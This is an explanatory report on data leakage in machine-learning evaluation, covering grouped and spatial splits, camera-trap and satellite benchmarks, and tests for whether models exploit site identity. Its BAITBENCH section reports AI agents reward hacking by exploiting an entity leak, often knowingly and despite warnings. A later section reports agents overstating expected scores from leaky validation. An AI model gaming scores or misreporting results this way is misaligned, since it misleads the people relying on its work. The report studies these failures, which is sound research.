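*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examines datasets that turn program files into pictures so that an image-recognition network can classify them. In one of these, MalNet-Tiny, two Android apps with different files produced identical pictures, and the published split put them on opposite sides. A search for duplicate files would miss this pair, even though the network receives the same input for both apps.

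The same answers can also appear on both sides of a benchmark's split. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) tested an AI agent that translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL and stores its past experience. In the original split, 264 of the 367 test items (72%) had the same correct translation as an item outside the test set. A new split that grouped items by correct translation removed this overlap. Related items also came from the same family of documentation pages, but grouping by both translation and family would have joined 96% of the 1,833 items into a single group. The new split therefore grouped by translation only, and 88 of its 113 test families also had items in the training data.

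Benchmarks rank methods, and a leak can change the ranking because it doesn't raise every method's score equally. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* copied a fifth of the test records into the training data of eight datasets. AUC rose by an average of 0.0255 for random forests but only 0.0065 for logistic regression, a simple linear method. A forest whose true AUC was 0.01 below that of logistic regression would therefore appear about 0.01 above it. In a similar experiment on about 2,000 datasets, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* found that duplicating 5% of the records inflated a single decision tree's score by 0.011 more than logistic regression's, and duplicating 30% inflated it by 0.064 more.

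Groups shared between training and test data probably favour the same methods as copied records do, because in both cases a model gains by isolating small sets of training records. In the ship recordings, using the same ships in training and test data changed which network ranked first. However, rankings often stay the same. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks whose test data come from hospitals, cameras or periods absent from training, cites evidence that for many tasks, models' scores on familiar and unfamiliar data are highly correlated.

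The inflation can also be small. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested methods for detecting false answers by language models, using a dataset with several questions about each of many scientists. One method had an AUC of 0.917 when questions about the same scientist could fall on both sides of the split, and 0.908 when they could not.

### Animals in camera-trap images

A camera trap is a camera fixed in the wild that takes pictures when heat or movement triggers it. Its pictures share a background, and each camera records its own mix of species. A model can therefore raise its score at a familiar camera by recognising the background and guessing the animals common there.

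Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how much worse recognition becomes at new cameras. They took 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, a small enough region that the species stayed the same. They trained a network on pictures that ten of the cameras had taken on even-numbered days, then tested it on odd-numbered days at those cameras and on nine cameras absent from training. The table gives the share of animals that the network named wrongly:

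| Input | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error more than doubled at new cameras in both cases. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the rise. Cropping, which removes most of the background, cut the gap from 22 percentage points to 11. The rest could come from the background that remains in a crop, from lighting and camera angle, or from new cameras whose pictures are harder.

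The test on familiar cameras separated training and test images by day, which is stricter than a random split. A camera trap often takes several frames of the same animal within seconds, and a random split could put some of these frames in the training data and others in the test data. That would probably have lowered the error further and widened the gap.

Before the yearly iWildCam competitions, most researchers trained and tested on the same cameras, according to *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019). The competitions published data already split by camera. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) explains that this was meant to avoid overfitting to one set of backgrounds. Every team that used the published split therefore reported a score for new cameras, even if it had not considered leakage.

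WILDS includes a version of iWildCam that tests models on images from both familiar and new cameras. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) lists 129,809 training images from 243 cameras, 8,154 test images from the same cameras and 42,791 test images from 48 others. The benchmark uses macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all species, so rare species count as much as common ones. A species' F1 score combines the share of its images that the model identifies with the share of the model's guesses of that species that are correct. On a scale of 0 to 100, the WILDS baseline scored 47.0 at familiar cameras and 31.0 at new ones.

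These figures are several years old, and recent models do much better at new cameras. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) adapted an open model, DeepFaune, to British wildlife. The adapted model correctly labelled 88.8% of 20,212 images from outside its training data, compared with 56.5% for the original DeepFaune and 59.0% for Google's SpeciesNet. This comparison required exact species names, which favours a model trained on British species. In a like-for-like comparison, the two versions of DeepFaune had almost the same macro F1, 0.855 for the original and 0.850 for the adapted model.

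The gap persists. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (November 2026) describes a similar model for sub-Saharan Africa. Its macro F1 was 0.991 on held-out pictures cropped to the animal and 0.902 on separate datasets. The two figures are not fully comparable, because on the separate datasets the software first had to find the animal. It failed in only 1.6% of those pictures, so this step probably explains little of the difference. Accuracy on the separate datasets was similar in desert, savanna and woodland (0.894 to 0.913), which suggests that the model does not depend on the background of one habitat.

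A larger change of place can still cut a model's accuracy sharply. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) adapted CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, to African camera-trap pictures. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% on African pictures to 16.2% on American ones. The two sets also contain different species, so unfamiliar backgrounds alone don't explain the drop.

Average accuracy over new cameras also hides large differences between them. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a large model trained on images of living things, on 546 cameras without further training. Accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162 others. They also question whether new cameras are the right test for most users, which a later section discusses.

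Some benchmarks show little or no gap between familiar and new locations. WILDS considered BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, but left it out because a model that listed the kinds of object in each scene did not perform substantially worse in new locations.

### Satellite images of the same scene

FMoW (Functional Map of the World) is a benchmark of satellite images labelled by the site's use, such as port or arena. In 2022, researchers used a technique called datamodels and found many test images that lay very close to a training image.

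A datamodel describes how the prediction for one test image depends on the choice of training images. The researchers train many networks, each on a random part of the training data, and record each network's output for the test image. They then fit a linear function to these outputs:

output ≈ θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if training image i was in the part used and 0 otherwise. The weight θᵢ estimates how much including that image changes the output. Training images with very large weights often show the same scene as the test image, so the researchers examined the ten training images with the largest weights for each test image.

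The researchers used coordinates to check the results. They counted a test image as leaked if any training image lay within a chosen distance, then calculated how often the nearby training image was among the ten with the largest weights. At every distance, ranking training images by weight worked better than the usual method of looking for images that a network represents similarly. Where no coordinates exist, someone has to look at the pictures. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, nine paid annotators reviewed the candidates, and for about 10% of test images more than half of the annotators marked a training image as showing the same scene.

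The coordinates also showed that about 20% of FMoW's test images were within a quarter of a mile of a training image, and about 80% were within 2.6 miles, even though the dataset's creators had already removed duplicates. Two images 2.6 miles apart may show different sites, so the 20% figure is the better guide to shared scenes. Neither figure measures how much the overlap raises scores, which would require comparing scores with and without the nearby images.

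WILDS also has a version of FMoW, which divides the images by date. Accuracy in the region of the world where the model did worst fell from 57.4% on images from the training period to 32.8% on later images. This drop reflects change over time and does not measure the effect of shared scenes.

### Two surveys that mostly leave groups out

Two 2026 studies compared the size of different kinds of leakage, but they provide almost no evidence about groups.

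*Which Leakage Types Matter?* reports 29 experiments on 2,047 public datasets. Choosing the best of ten models by their test scores raised AUC by 0.040 on average. Reporting only the best result from ten random seeds raised it by 0.045. Including the test records when calculating the averages used to rescale features changed AUC by less than 0.005.

The survey measured leakage from shared groups on only one dataset, of advertisement clicks. Randomly assigning records to folds gave an AUC 0.01 higher than keeping each advertisement's records in one fold. The survey could not test more datasets because most public ones are uploaded without their identifier columns. Without those columns nobody can build a grouped split, but static covariates may still reveal the group. The survey's "clean" comparison also used random folds, so it already included the group leak on any dataset with hidden groups.

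*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* did not study groups and lists this as a limitation. One of its experiments resembles a test of identifier leakage but measures leakage of test labels. The researcher added a random category unrelated to the label, then replaced each category with the average label of its records, including those in the test set. AUC for logistic regression rose by 5.87 points when a category had about two records, but by only 0.61 with about fifty, because each test label then made up a smaller part of the average. With a real site offset, the inflation instead grows with the number of records per site, so the small effect at fifty records does not show that leakage would be small in a dataset with fifty records per station.

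### BAITBENCH

AI agents based on language models now carry out whole machine-learning projects, writing code, training models and trying to improve a score. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents use a shortcut that raises the score but doesn't work on new data. One of its three tasks contains a leak between groups, called entities, which could stand for users or devices.

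The data are artificial, so the size of the leak is known exactly. Each record has 50 numerical features and an entity number, and its label is

y = βᵀx + b(entity) + noise

This is the site-offset model from earlier in the report, with entities in place of sites. Here f(x) is a weighted sum of the features, and the offsets are random and unrelated to the features. The weighted sum accounts for about 40% of the variance in the labels, the offset for 40% and the noise for 20%. Each entity has four records in the training data and one in the public test set.

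These shares determine the scores that different solutions should get. A model that learns the weighted sum perfectly and ignores the entity has an R² of 0.40. If it also estimates the offset from the entity's four training records, its squared error falls to 0.20 × (1 + 1/4) = 0.25 of the variance, and R² rises to 0.75.

A simpler shortcut is to predict the average label of the entity's four training records. This also gives about 0.75, because records from the same entity have almost identical features. The features therefore effectively identify the entity, so deleting the entity number would not remove the leak.

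The agents never see the hidden test set, which contains only new entities. The model that does not use the entity still scores 0.40 on it. A solution that uses the average label of an unrelated training entity as its prediction has an expected R² of about −0.85. A careful solution that uses an offset for known entities and none for new ones falls from 0.75 to 0.40.

Prasad and colleagues ran seven models through each task 60 times, with datasets of 100, 10,000 and 100,000 records. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then judged whether each submitted solution was reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. The results for the entity task were:

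| Agent | Reward hacking, Claude as judge | Reward hacking, GPT as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 of 58 | 32 of 58 |

The average over agents and judges was 82.5%, the highest of the three tasks. Kimi's rate was lower partly because it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs across all tasks.

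The judges' instructions for identifying "reward hacking" also covered ordinary model fitting that produced a large gap between the public and hidden scores, so the label doesn't necessarily imply intent. With 100 records, the training data contain only 20 entities, which in effect give 20 different sets of features from which to learn 50 weights. An ordinary regression can't learn the weighted sum well from so few and will partly memorise the entities. But this can't explain the overall rate, because the rate for this task did not fall steadily as the datasets grew, and the weighted sum is easy to learn with 10,000 records.

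In half of the runs, the agents were told only to get the lowest error on the public test set, which they could do by using the entity number. The other runs are more informative because their instructions explicitly mentioned entity overlap and ruled out any improvement that depended on leakage. Across all three tasks, this warning lowered the rate of reward hacking only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the change, with a drop of 24.4 points. DeepSeek's rate rose by 8.3 points, which could be chance.

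Many agents noticed the shortcut. Both judges found reward hacking in 681 runs, and a third model read what the agents in those runs had written about their work. In 43% of the runs, the agent had identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful method. In another 17%, it had questioned whether the method was valid but submitted it anyway. Asking agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid did not reduce reward hacking. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the rate was 56.3% with this request and 55.6% without it.

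### Agents that choose their own split

In BAITBENCH, the agents received a leaky test set. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) studies a situation closer to that of a researcher who must choose a split. Agents built models from financial data divided into periods called eras and reported how well they expected the models to do. These expectations could then be compared with the models' actual scores.

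Each label covered 20 days, so labels from neighbouring eras overlapped, and the features of neighbouring eras were nearly identical. Holding out a random set of whole eras keeps each era on one side of the split but leaves close neighbours of the held-out eras in the training data. Testing on one weather station after training on another in the same valley has the same problem.

Agents validated their models in this way in 28 runs, and in 26 of those they claimed a result more than 0.2 above the true score. Claude Sonnet made this mistake in 18 of its 35 runs in the conditions compared, Claude Opus in 5, and Claude Fable in none. Several Opus and Fable agents detected the leak and chose a split that kept neighbouring eras apart.

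When the instructions prescribed a grouped split with a gap between the training and validation eras, no agent's claim exceeded its score by more than 0.049. This instruction worked much better than the warning in BAITBENCH, probably because it specified a procedure and left the agents no leaky score to improve. The study covers only one kind of data, grouped by time period, so it is only indirect evidence of whether agents would hold out whole hospitals or weather stations without being told to.

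## How can one tell whether a model is using the location?

A researcher cannot tell from a held-out score alone whether a model recognises places or has learned something that holds elsewhere. The further tests needed range from a few minutes of counting to hundreds of refits. A model gains from location only if its inputs reveal the site, the outcome differs between sites, and training leads the model to use that difference. Most tests examine only one of these conditions, so no single test is enough.

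Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, ran most of the tests on one dataset for recognising Parkinson's disease from the way people walk. It has 159 measurements for each of 133 people, who crossed a pressure-sensitive walkway at one of three sites. Each person has only one record, so no person can be in both the training and test data, but any of the sites can be in both.

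### Counting constant columns

The researcher finds the static covariates by counting each column's distinct values within each site, then counts how many sites share each combination of static values. If nearly every combination belongs to only one site, the columns together identify the site by proxy.

A table of outcomes by site is equally easy to make. In the walking data, all 49 people from the JHOC site had Parkinson's disease and none of the 49 from Bayview did. Only VA-Seattle had both groups, with 16 patients and 19 controls. The table depends on correct site labels. In an early analysis, Sifat and colleagues merged the JHOC patients and the Bayview controls into one site, which then appeared to have both groups. They discarded those results after checking the dataset's official description.

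Counting misses inputs that change from record to record but still reveal the site, such as images, sound recordings and rounding habits. It also can't show whether a model uses the columns identified this way.

### Scoring a site-only baseline

A researcher can score a site-only baseline on the same split and with the same measure as the model. If the baseline scores close to the model, recognising the site would be enough to explain the result.

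In the walking data, a model given only the site had an AUC of 0.955, while one given only the 159 walking measurements had an AUC of 0.882. Adding the measurements to a model that already had site, age and sex changed its AUC from 0.953 to 0.950. A model given only age and sex had an AUC of 0.755, so Sifat and colleagues recommend also scoring a baseline that uses such variables.

The same baseline works when the groups are people. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, reviewed studies that track mental wellbeing with algorithms. About 77% of the studies ignored each patient's usual state in their comparisons, although predicting each patient's own average can explain more than 80% of the variance in some mood measures. *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* compared simple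 rules with machine-learning models on seven datasets from health apps. The best simple rule always predicted either the user's last answer or the user's average so far, and it sometimes matched or beat untuned models.

A high baseline does not prove that the model recognises sites, and leakage through neighbouring sites or shared dates can still occur when the baseline is low.

### Training a site probe

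A site probe takes the model's inputs and predicts the site instead of the outcome. The researcher tests it on held-out records from the same sites and compares it with guessing. If outcomes differ between sites, training a separate probe for each outcome is better. Otherwise the probe could distinguish JHOC from Bayview just by detecting Parkinson's disease.

Sifat and colleagues tested how well walking measurements could distinguish between sites. Among the patients, the measurements distinguished JHOC from VA-Seattle with an AUC of 0.956, compared with 0.749 for age and sex. Among the controls, they distinguished Bayview from VA-Seattle with an AUC of 0.883, only slightly better than the 0.848 for age and sex. The walking data therefore contain information about the site, but among the controls much of it could come from differences in age.

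A successful probe shows only that information about the location is available, not that the model uses it. In the pneumonia experiments, a network could recognise the hospital just as easily when both hospitals had the same prevalence, but doing so did not help it predict pneumonia. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because a more powerful model might still identify the site from the same inputs.

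The partial confounder test comes closer to measuring use because it examines the model's predictions instead of its inputs. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) presents the test, which checks whether predictions still depend on a variable such as site once the true label is known. For example, it could show whether a model gives higher risks to patients from one hospital even when all the patients being compared have pneumonia. Applied to models trained on brain scans of 1,865 people, the test revealed previously unreported confounders and showed that established correction methods sometimes fail. A positive result may not mean that the model is using the hospital's identity, because one hospital's pneumonia patients may really be sicker.

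### Measuring the split gap

To measure the split gap, one runs the same model twice with the same settings, once under a random split and once under a split by site. A model that relies on the site should score clearly higher under the random split. The test misses any leak present in both splits, such as one through dates shared by the training and test data.

A gap between the random-split and grouped scores can also have causes other than leakage. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) is an exchange between researchers who disagree about how to interpret such a gap. Max Little argues that leaving out a person can remove the only examples of some pattern, so the model underfits and the grouped score is too low. Sohrab Saeb's team replies that a random split would let a model "diagnose" Parkinson's disease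 from the length of people's noses, because the same people are in the training data. Little recommends running both splits, looking for an unexpected difference, and then fixing the confound itself, because changing the split only measures it.

Each cause of a gap calls for a different additional run:

| Possible cause | Additional run | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer training records | Random split with the training set cut to the size that the grouped split leaves | Score falls to the grouped score |
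| Values or classes absent from the training sites | Separate scores for left-out records inside and outside the range of the training data | Most of the loss is outside the range |
| Different share of positive cases | Resample the test records to match the share in the random split | Score recovers |
| Different usual level at the new site | Subtract the model's average error at each left-out site and score again | Score recovers |
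| Site is hard to predict | Train and test within the left-out site | Score is low there too |
| Inputs relate to the outcome differently at the new site | Train and test within the left-out site | Local model does better, even after correcting the level |
| Model relies on recognising the site | Refit without the identifying inputs under both splits | Random-split score falls, grouped score holds or rises |

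*Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* cites an earlier study of three hurricanes, in which power-outage models gave unrealistic predictions for new regions where the wind was stronger than in the training data.

Missing classes can make a grouped test impossible. In the walking data, leaving out JHOC gives a test set with no controls, so an AUC can't be calculated. Sifat and colleagues trained on JHOC and Bayview and tested on VA-Seattle, which gave an AUC of 0.576, but in that training data the site completely determines the diagnosis. Within VA-Seattle alone, the AUC was 0.668. With only 35 people there, the 95% interval runs from 0.477 to 0.836, so we can't tell from this result whether the walking measurements detect Parkinson's disease at all.

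A gap between scores on two test sets can come mostly from a change in the share of positive cases. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, studied a popular dataset of real and fake news in which all the real articles come from one news agency. A classifier's F1 score fell from 0.991 under a random split to 0.807 when the test articles came from different topic sections, but the share of fake articles in the test set had fallen too, from 46% to 12%. After resampling to restore the original share, F1 was 0.943, so about three quarters of the drop came from the change in that share.

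Differences between sites in the usual level of the outcome matter most for R². *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated* (2026) predicted how much people move during a brain scan, leaving out each of 19 sites in turn. It warns that a negative R² in such a test is evidence against a single formula that works at every site, but does not prove that the relation is absent within each site, because the sites may differ in how much people usually move.

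### Leakage or a real difference between sites

Lasko and colleagues divide the reasons clinical models fail at new sites into experimental and inherent sources. Experimental sources are under the researcher's control and include overfitting, leakage and labels defined differently at the new site. For example, a commercial sepsis model performed worse at least partly because the new data used a more careful definition of sepsis. Inherent sources are part of how the data arise, such as differences in patients and in the tests doctors order. Lasko and colleagues know of no experiment that measures how much each kind contributes.

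When a model performs worse at a new site, a common response is to add records from that site to the training and test data. Lasko and colleagues observe that performance then recovers, but can fall back to nearly random at a third site. The recovery does not show which of the two kinds of cause lowered performance, because the added records let the model learn both the site's offset and its local practices.

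Refitting the model without the inputs that identify the site, while still leaving the new site out of training, is more informative. If the model had relied on those inputs instead of features that work at every site, its score at the new site should rise. If local practices differ, the score should stay low, while a model trained within the new site should do well.

When a model has separate parts, retraining only one of them can show which part a change in the data affects. Lasko and colleagues describe a system that uses retinal scans to refer patients to an eye specialist. Its error rate was 5.5% on its own test data and 46% on scans from another type of scanner. One part converted the scan into a map of tissue layers, and another made the decision from that map. Retraining only the first part cut the error on the new scanner to 3%, because the images had changed but the relation between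 tissue and disease had not.

### Refitting without suspect columns

This test scores the model with and without the suspect columns, under both a random and a grouped split. If the columns identify the site, removing them should lower the random-split score and either raise the grouped score or leave it unchanged. The ship recordings showed this pattern when Hashemi and colleagues removed the ship number. The power-outage study recommends that every paper in its field report such a comparison for static covariates.

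The test can miss a leak when other inputs carry the same information. In the news data, the two classes shared no topic labels, so a model given only the topic label classified every article correctly. Verma removed that label, the agency's name and all duplicate articles, but F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. After Verma deleted the 1,000 most influential words, F1 was still 0.926, because the agency's writing style runs through the whole text. When Verma applied models trained on this dataset to a separate collection of fact-checked statements, their AUC was only 0.54 to 0.57. Those statements are much shorter than news articles, which probably explains part of the fall.

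### Why importance rankings do not flag the leak

Many researchers check a ranking of the most important features for anything suspicious. For decision trees, the usual ranking measures how much each feature reduces the error on the training data. In the site-offset example, the offset accounts for three times as much of the variance as f(x), so the station number ranks far above the weather features. A reader could easily conclude that the model has found the main cause of temperature differences. In the land-cover study near Marburg, location variables ranked highest for the same reason, and a procedure that repeatedly drops the lowest-ranked features did not remove them.

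Calculating importance on left-out sites is more useful. The researcher shuffles one column in those records and measures how much the score falls. In the worked example, a new station receives the offset of an unrelated training station both before and after the shuffle. The expected R² stays at −0.40, so the station number has an importance of about zero. A column that ranks first on the training data but has no importance at new sites is a likely identifier. To find out whether it also makes predictions worse, the researcher has to refit the model without it. In this example, that raises R² to 0.20.

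### Shuffling labels between groups

Identity confounding occurs when a model diagnoses patients by recognising the person or site instead of the disease. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) measure it with a restricted permutation test, which shuffles the labels but gives all of a person's records the same new label. The shuffle breaks the link between the inputs and the disease, but a model can still recognise each person and repeat the label it learned for them.

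Suppose eight people, four of whom have Parkinson's disease, each make two voice recordings. One recording from each person goes into the training set and the other into the test set. Only the four patients' voices tremble. A voice-matching model recognises the speaker and repeats the diagnosis from the training recording. A tremor model uses only whether a voice trembles, and predicts the most common diagnosis among the training voices that match it in this respect. Both models classify all eight test recordings correctly.

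There are 70 ways to give four of the eight people the label "patient". The researcher retrains both models on each:

| Shuffled labels | Number of ways | Voice-matching model | Tremor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "patients" in each tremor group | 36 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Three in one group, one in the other | 32 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| All four in the same group | 2 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The p-value is the share of shuffles on which the model scores at least as well as it does on the real labels. It is 1 for the voice-matching model, so the test gives no evidence that this model detects the disease. For the tremor model it is 2/70, or about 0.03. The median of the shuffled scores shows how well a model can score from recognition alone. It is 100% for the voice-matching model and 50%, the same as guessing, for the tremor model.

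Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to voice recordings made on phones. With 22 people, the AUCs on shuffled labels centred on 0.95, and the AUC on the real labels fell in the middle of them, so the classifier was mostly recognising speakers. On finger-tapping data, the real AUC was in the upper tail of the shuffled ones, which suggests that the model also detected the disease. The shuffled AUCs fell as the number of people rose, because individuals become harder to tell apart.

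The test also addresses Little's objection about underfitting. Every fit can use the random split, so a high score on shuffled labels can't come from a grouped split that is too hard. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, demonstrated this with simulated data in which the disease had no effect. AUC was 0.80 under a random split and 0.57 when the training and test sets contained different people, while the median AUC with shuffled labels was 0.77. They also found signs of underfitting in the phone data, but concluded that it could not explain the gap by itself.

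*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* used both the shuffled-label test and an identity probe. The probe identified every child correctly, and the shuffled-label test then showed that the classifier could use a child's identity to predict the diagnosis.

This version of the test requires each group to have a single label, so it suits chronic diseases but not daily weather at a station. It also needs enough groups. With six hospitals, three with each label, there are only 20 possible labellings, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.05.

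### Shuffling labels within sites

When a site has records with different outcomes, the researcher can shuffle the outcome labels among its records. Each site keeps its share of positive cases, so a model can still gain by recognising the site, but the shuffle breaks any other link between the inputs and the outcome. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* used this method to test whether a model had learned anything beyond the site. A score on the real labels well above the scores on shuffled labels suggests that the model had learned more than the site.

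The more familiar check, shuffling all labels without regard to site or person, can't detect this problem. It breaks the link between site and outcome too, so even a model that relies entirely on the site falls to chance. In the news data, shuffling all labels gave an AUC of 0.497, although a metadata field was enough to classify every article. This result is good evidence against a programming error in the analysis, but not against a shortcut in the data.

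In the walking data, AUC averaged 0.498 after unrestricted shuffles of the labels and 0.867 after shuffles within sites, with 95% of the within-site results between 0.805 and 0.926. The real labels gave 0.908 with the same settings, within that range.

This does not prove that the model used only the site. Because JHOC had only patients and Bayview only controls, 98 of the 133 labels could not change, and a model could still learn real signs of Parkinson's disease from them. Sifat and colleagues therefore report no p-value. When nearly every site has a single outcome, no test can separate the disease from the site.

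### The bioLeak package

*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes an R package that automates some of these checks for biomedical data. The user specifies which column defines the groups, such as patient, laboratory batch or study. The package then builds a grouped split and fits preprocessing steps, such as filling in missing values, using only the training folds. An audit of the fitted model compares its score with scores on shuffled labels and tests whether the folds coincide with batches or studies. It also searches for features that predict the label suspiciously well and for near-duplicate records across the training and test sets.

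The package measures inflation by running a naive and a guarded analysis on the same repeated cross-validation. For each repeat r it calculates

Δᵣ = naive score − guarded score

and reports both the mean and a robust average called ΔLSI, which gives less weight to unusual repeats. To test whether the difference could be chance, it randomly reverses the signs of the Δᵣ and counts how often their average is as large as the real one. It gives a p-value from five repeats and a confidence interval from ten, and Korkmaz recommends at least 20.

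In a case study, Korkmaz predicted three-year survival from the activity of 2,000 genes in 2,015 ovarian cancer samples from 14 studies. Four analyses, each differing from the previous one in a single respect, separate the causes of the gap:

| Analysis | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole studies left out, 100 genes selected within each training set | 0.610 |
| Whole studies left out, all genes | 0.682 |
| Random split, all genes | 0.717 |
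| Random split, all genes and three deliberately leaky features | 0.810 |

Changing the split accounted for only 0.035 of the 0.200 gap, and part of that may reflect near-identical samples that appeared in more than one study. The leaky features, which included each study's average outcome, added 0.093. The remaining 0.072 came from using all the genes, which is not leakage. These shares would differ if Korkmaz had made the changes in another order.

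ΔLSI for a naive and a guarded analysis of these data was 0.181 (95% interval 0.174 to 0.187). Both analyses used the same folds, so this figure excludes the effect of the split. When the folds differ, as they must when comparing a random split with a grouped one, the package reports only the averages, without a p-value or an interval. The measure is therefore better suited to assessing the effect of leaky features than the effect of the split.

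The audit's output can also be misleading. The association between folds and studies was 1.000 in the sound analysis, because each fold was one study, and only 0.079 under the random split. The search for suspicious features flags single features that score above 0.9, so it missed a noisy copy of the outcome that scored 0.54. A joint search over all features did separate the leaky data from the clean data. In simulations, the faster version of the shuffling check flagged 84% of datasets that had a real signal and no leak, so a positive result shows only that the model predicts something, with or without a leak.

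The audit does not train a site probe, and the user must supply the groups. If the data have no column for the hospital or study, none of the audit's checks can reconstruct one.

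## How are splits that hold out whole sites built?

To build a grouped split, a researcher chooses the unit to hold out, assigns each unit to one fold, and keeps the fold used for scoring out of all tuning and data preparation. A mistake at any of these steps can let location identity leak again. Even a correct split may leave too few sites for a precise score.

### Choosing the unit

The held-out unit should be whatever will be new when the model is used, so two projects with the same data may need different splits. With heart recordings from several hospitals, for example, a model for future patients of those hospitals needs a split by patient, a model that must work with a new make of recorder needs a split by device, and a model for other hospitals needs a split by hospital. For power outages, the unit may be an event, because every storm a forecaster faces is new.

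The number of units, not the number of rows, limits what a test can show. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 short segments of brain-wave recordings from 30 people, which count as a sample of 30 for a claim about new people.

Units are often nested, with scans inside patients, patients inside hospitals and hospitals inside countries. Holding out a larger unit also holds out every smaller unit inside it, but allows fewer separate tests. A dataset of 10,000 scans might come from 2,000 patients, 20 hospitals and four countries, so a split by country allows only four separate tests.

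A split by site can still leave other units on both sides. For example, a patient who had scans at two hospitals can appear in both the training and test data. The researcher can merge hospitals that share patients into one group, but a chain of shared patients may join nearly all of them, the same obstacle as in the database-translation benchmark. Alternatively, the researcher can delete from the training data every record of a patient who also appears in the test hospital.

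Different stations nearly always have records from the same dates, so a test on new places at new times has to hold out both stations and dates. The researcher divides the stations into five sets and the years into five periods, picks one set and one period for testing, and trains only on the other four sets in the other four periods. The test data are 1/5 × 1/5 = 4% of the records and the training data are 4/5 × 4/5 = 64%. The remaining 32% share either a station or a period with the test data, so the researcher discards them for that round. Testing every record once takes 25 models. With ten sets and ten periods, each model trains on 81% of the records, but the researcher has to fit 100 models.

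### Grouped k-fold and leave-one-site-out

For grouped k-fold, the standard routine in scikit-learn sorts the groups by record count, from largest to smallest, and puts each one in the fold that has the fewest records so far. Cross-validation then proceeds as in ordinary k-fold, which discards no records and trains each model on about (k − 1)/k of them.

Leave-one-site-out trains one model per site, using the data from all the other sites. Each model therefore resembles the final model more closely than one from five-fold cross-validation does. This matters when there are few sites, because the error at new sites falls as the number of training sites grows. With hundreds of sites, the gain is small and the method takes much more computation. The 531 river basins in the hydrology study would need 531 neural networks instead of ten. For ordinary cross-validation, Hornung and colleagues advise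 against leaving out one record at a time because the estimate varies more, and they prefer repeated runs with many folds. The same reasoning probably applies to sites when there are many.

Neither design keeps neighbouring sites apart, so a model can still borrow a neighbour's offset.

### Blocks, clusters and buffers

Spatial designs group the sites by their position on the map. Sun and colleagues describe four kinds:

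- **Blocks:** the researcher lays a grid over the map, and each cell, or a set of cells, becomes a fold.
- **Clusters:** an algorithm such as k-means groups nearby points, and each cluster becomes a fold.
- **Named regions:** existing areas such as counties become the folds.
- **Buffered leave-one-out:** each point in turn is the test set, and the researcher removes all points within a chosen distance of it from the training data. A variant tests on every point inside a small disc.

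Grid blocks are drawn without regard to the landscape, so a block may join places on opposite sides of a river. It may also contain no data, as did two of the nine cells that Sun and colleagues laid over Chicago. Points near the edge of a block are still close to training points in the next one. Excluding the points in a buffer around the block prevents this but discards more data.

*Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) compared these designs in a simulation where the true error could be calculated. Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues generated 100 artificial landscapes of 2,500 points each, all following the same rules, and trained a random forest on each. The true error was the forest's error on the other 99 landscapes. They then used each design to estimate this error from a single landscape and counted how often the estimate fell in the range that covered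 90% of the true values.

The table shows the best setting for each design. Distances are fractions of the landscape's width. The training shares are calculated from the geometry, assuming a test area in the middle of the map.

| Design | Setting | Models to fit | Share of points left for training | Estimates in the right range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 10 folds | 10 | 90% | 2% |
| Clusters | 10 clusters, buffer 0.15 | 10 | about 65% | 60% |
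| Blocks | 9 blocks, buffer 0.24 | 9 | 39% | 61% |
| Discs | radius 0.21, buffer 0.18 | 2,500 | 52% | 60% |
| Single points | buffer 0.48 | 2,500 | 28% | 7% |

Random folds nearly always underestimated the error. The three designs that combined a contiguous test area with a buffer did about equally well, so the ones that take less computation are the better choice. Too much separation made the error estimates too high, because with only two clusters or two blocks the models had too little training data.

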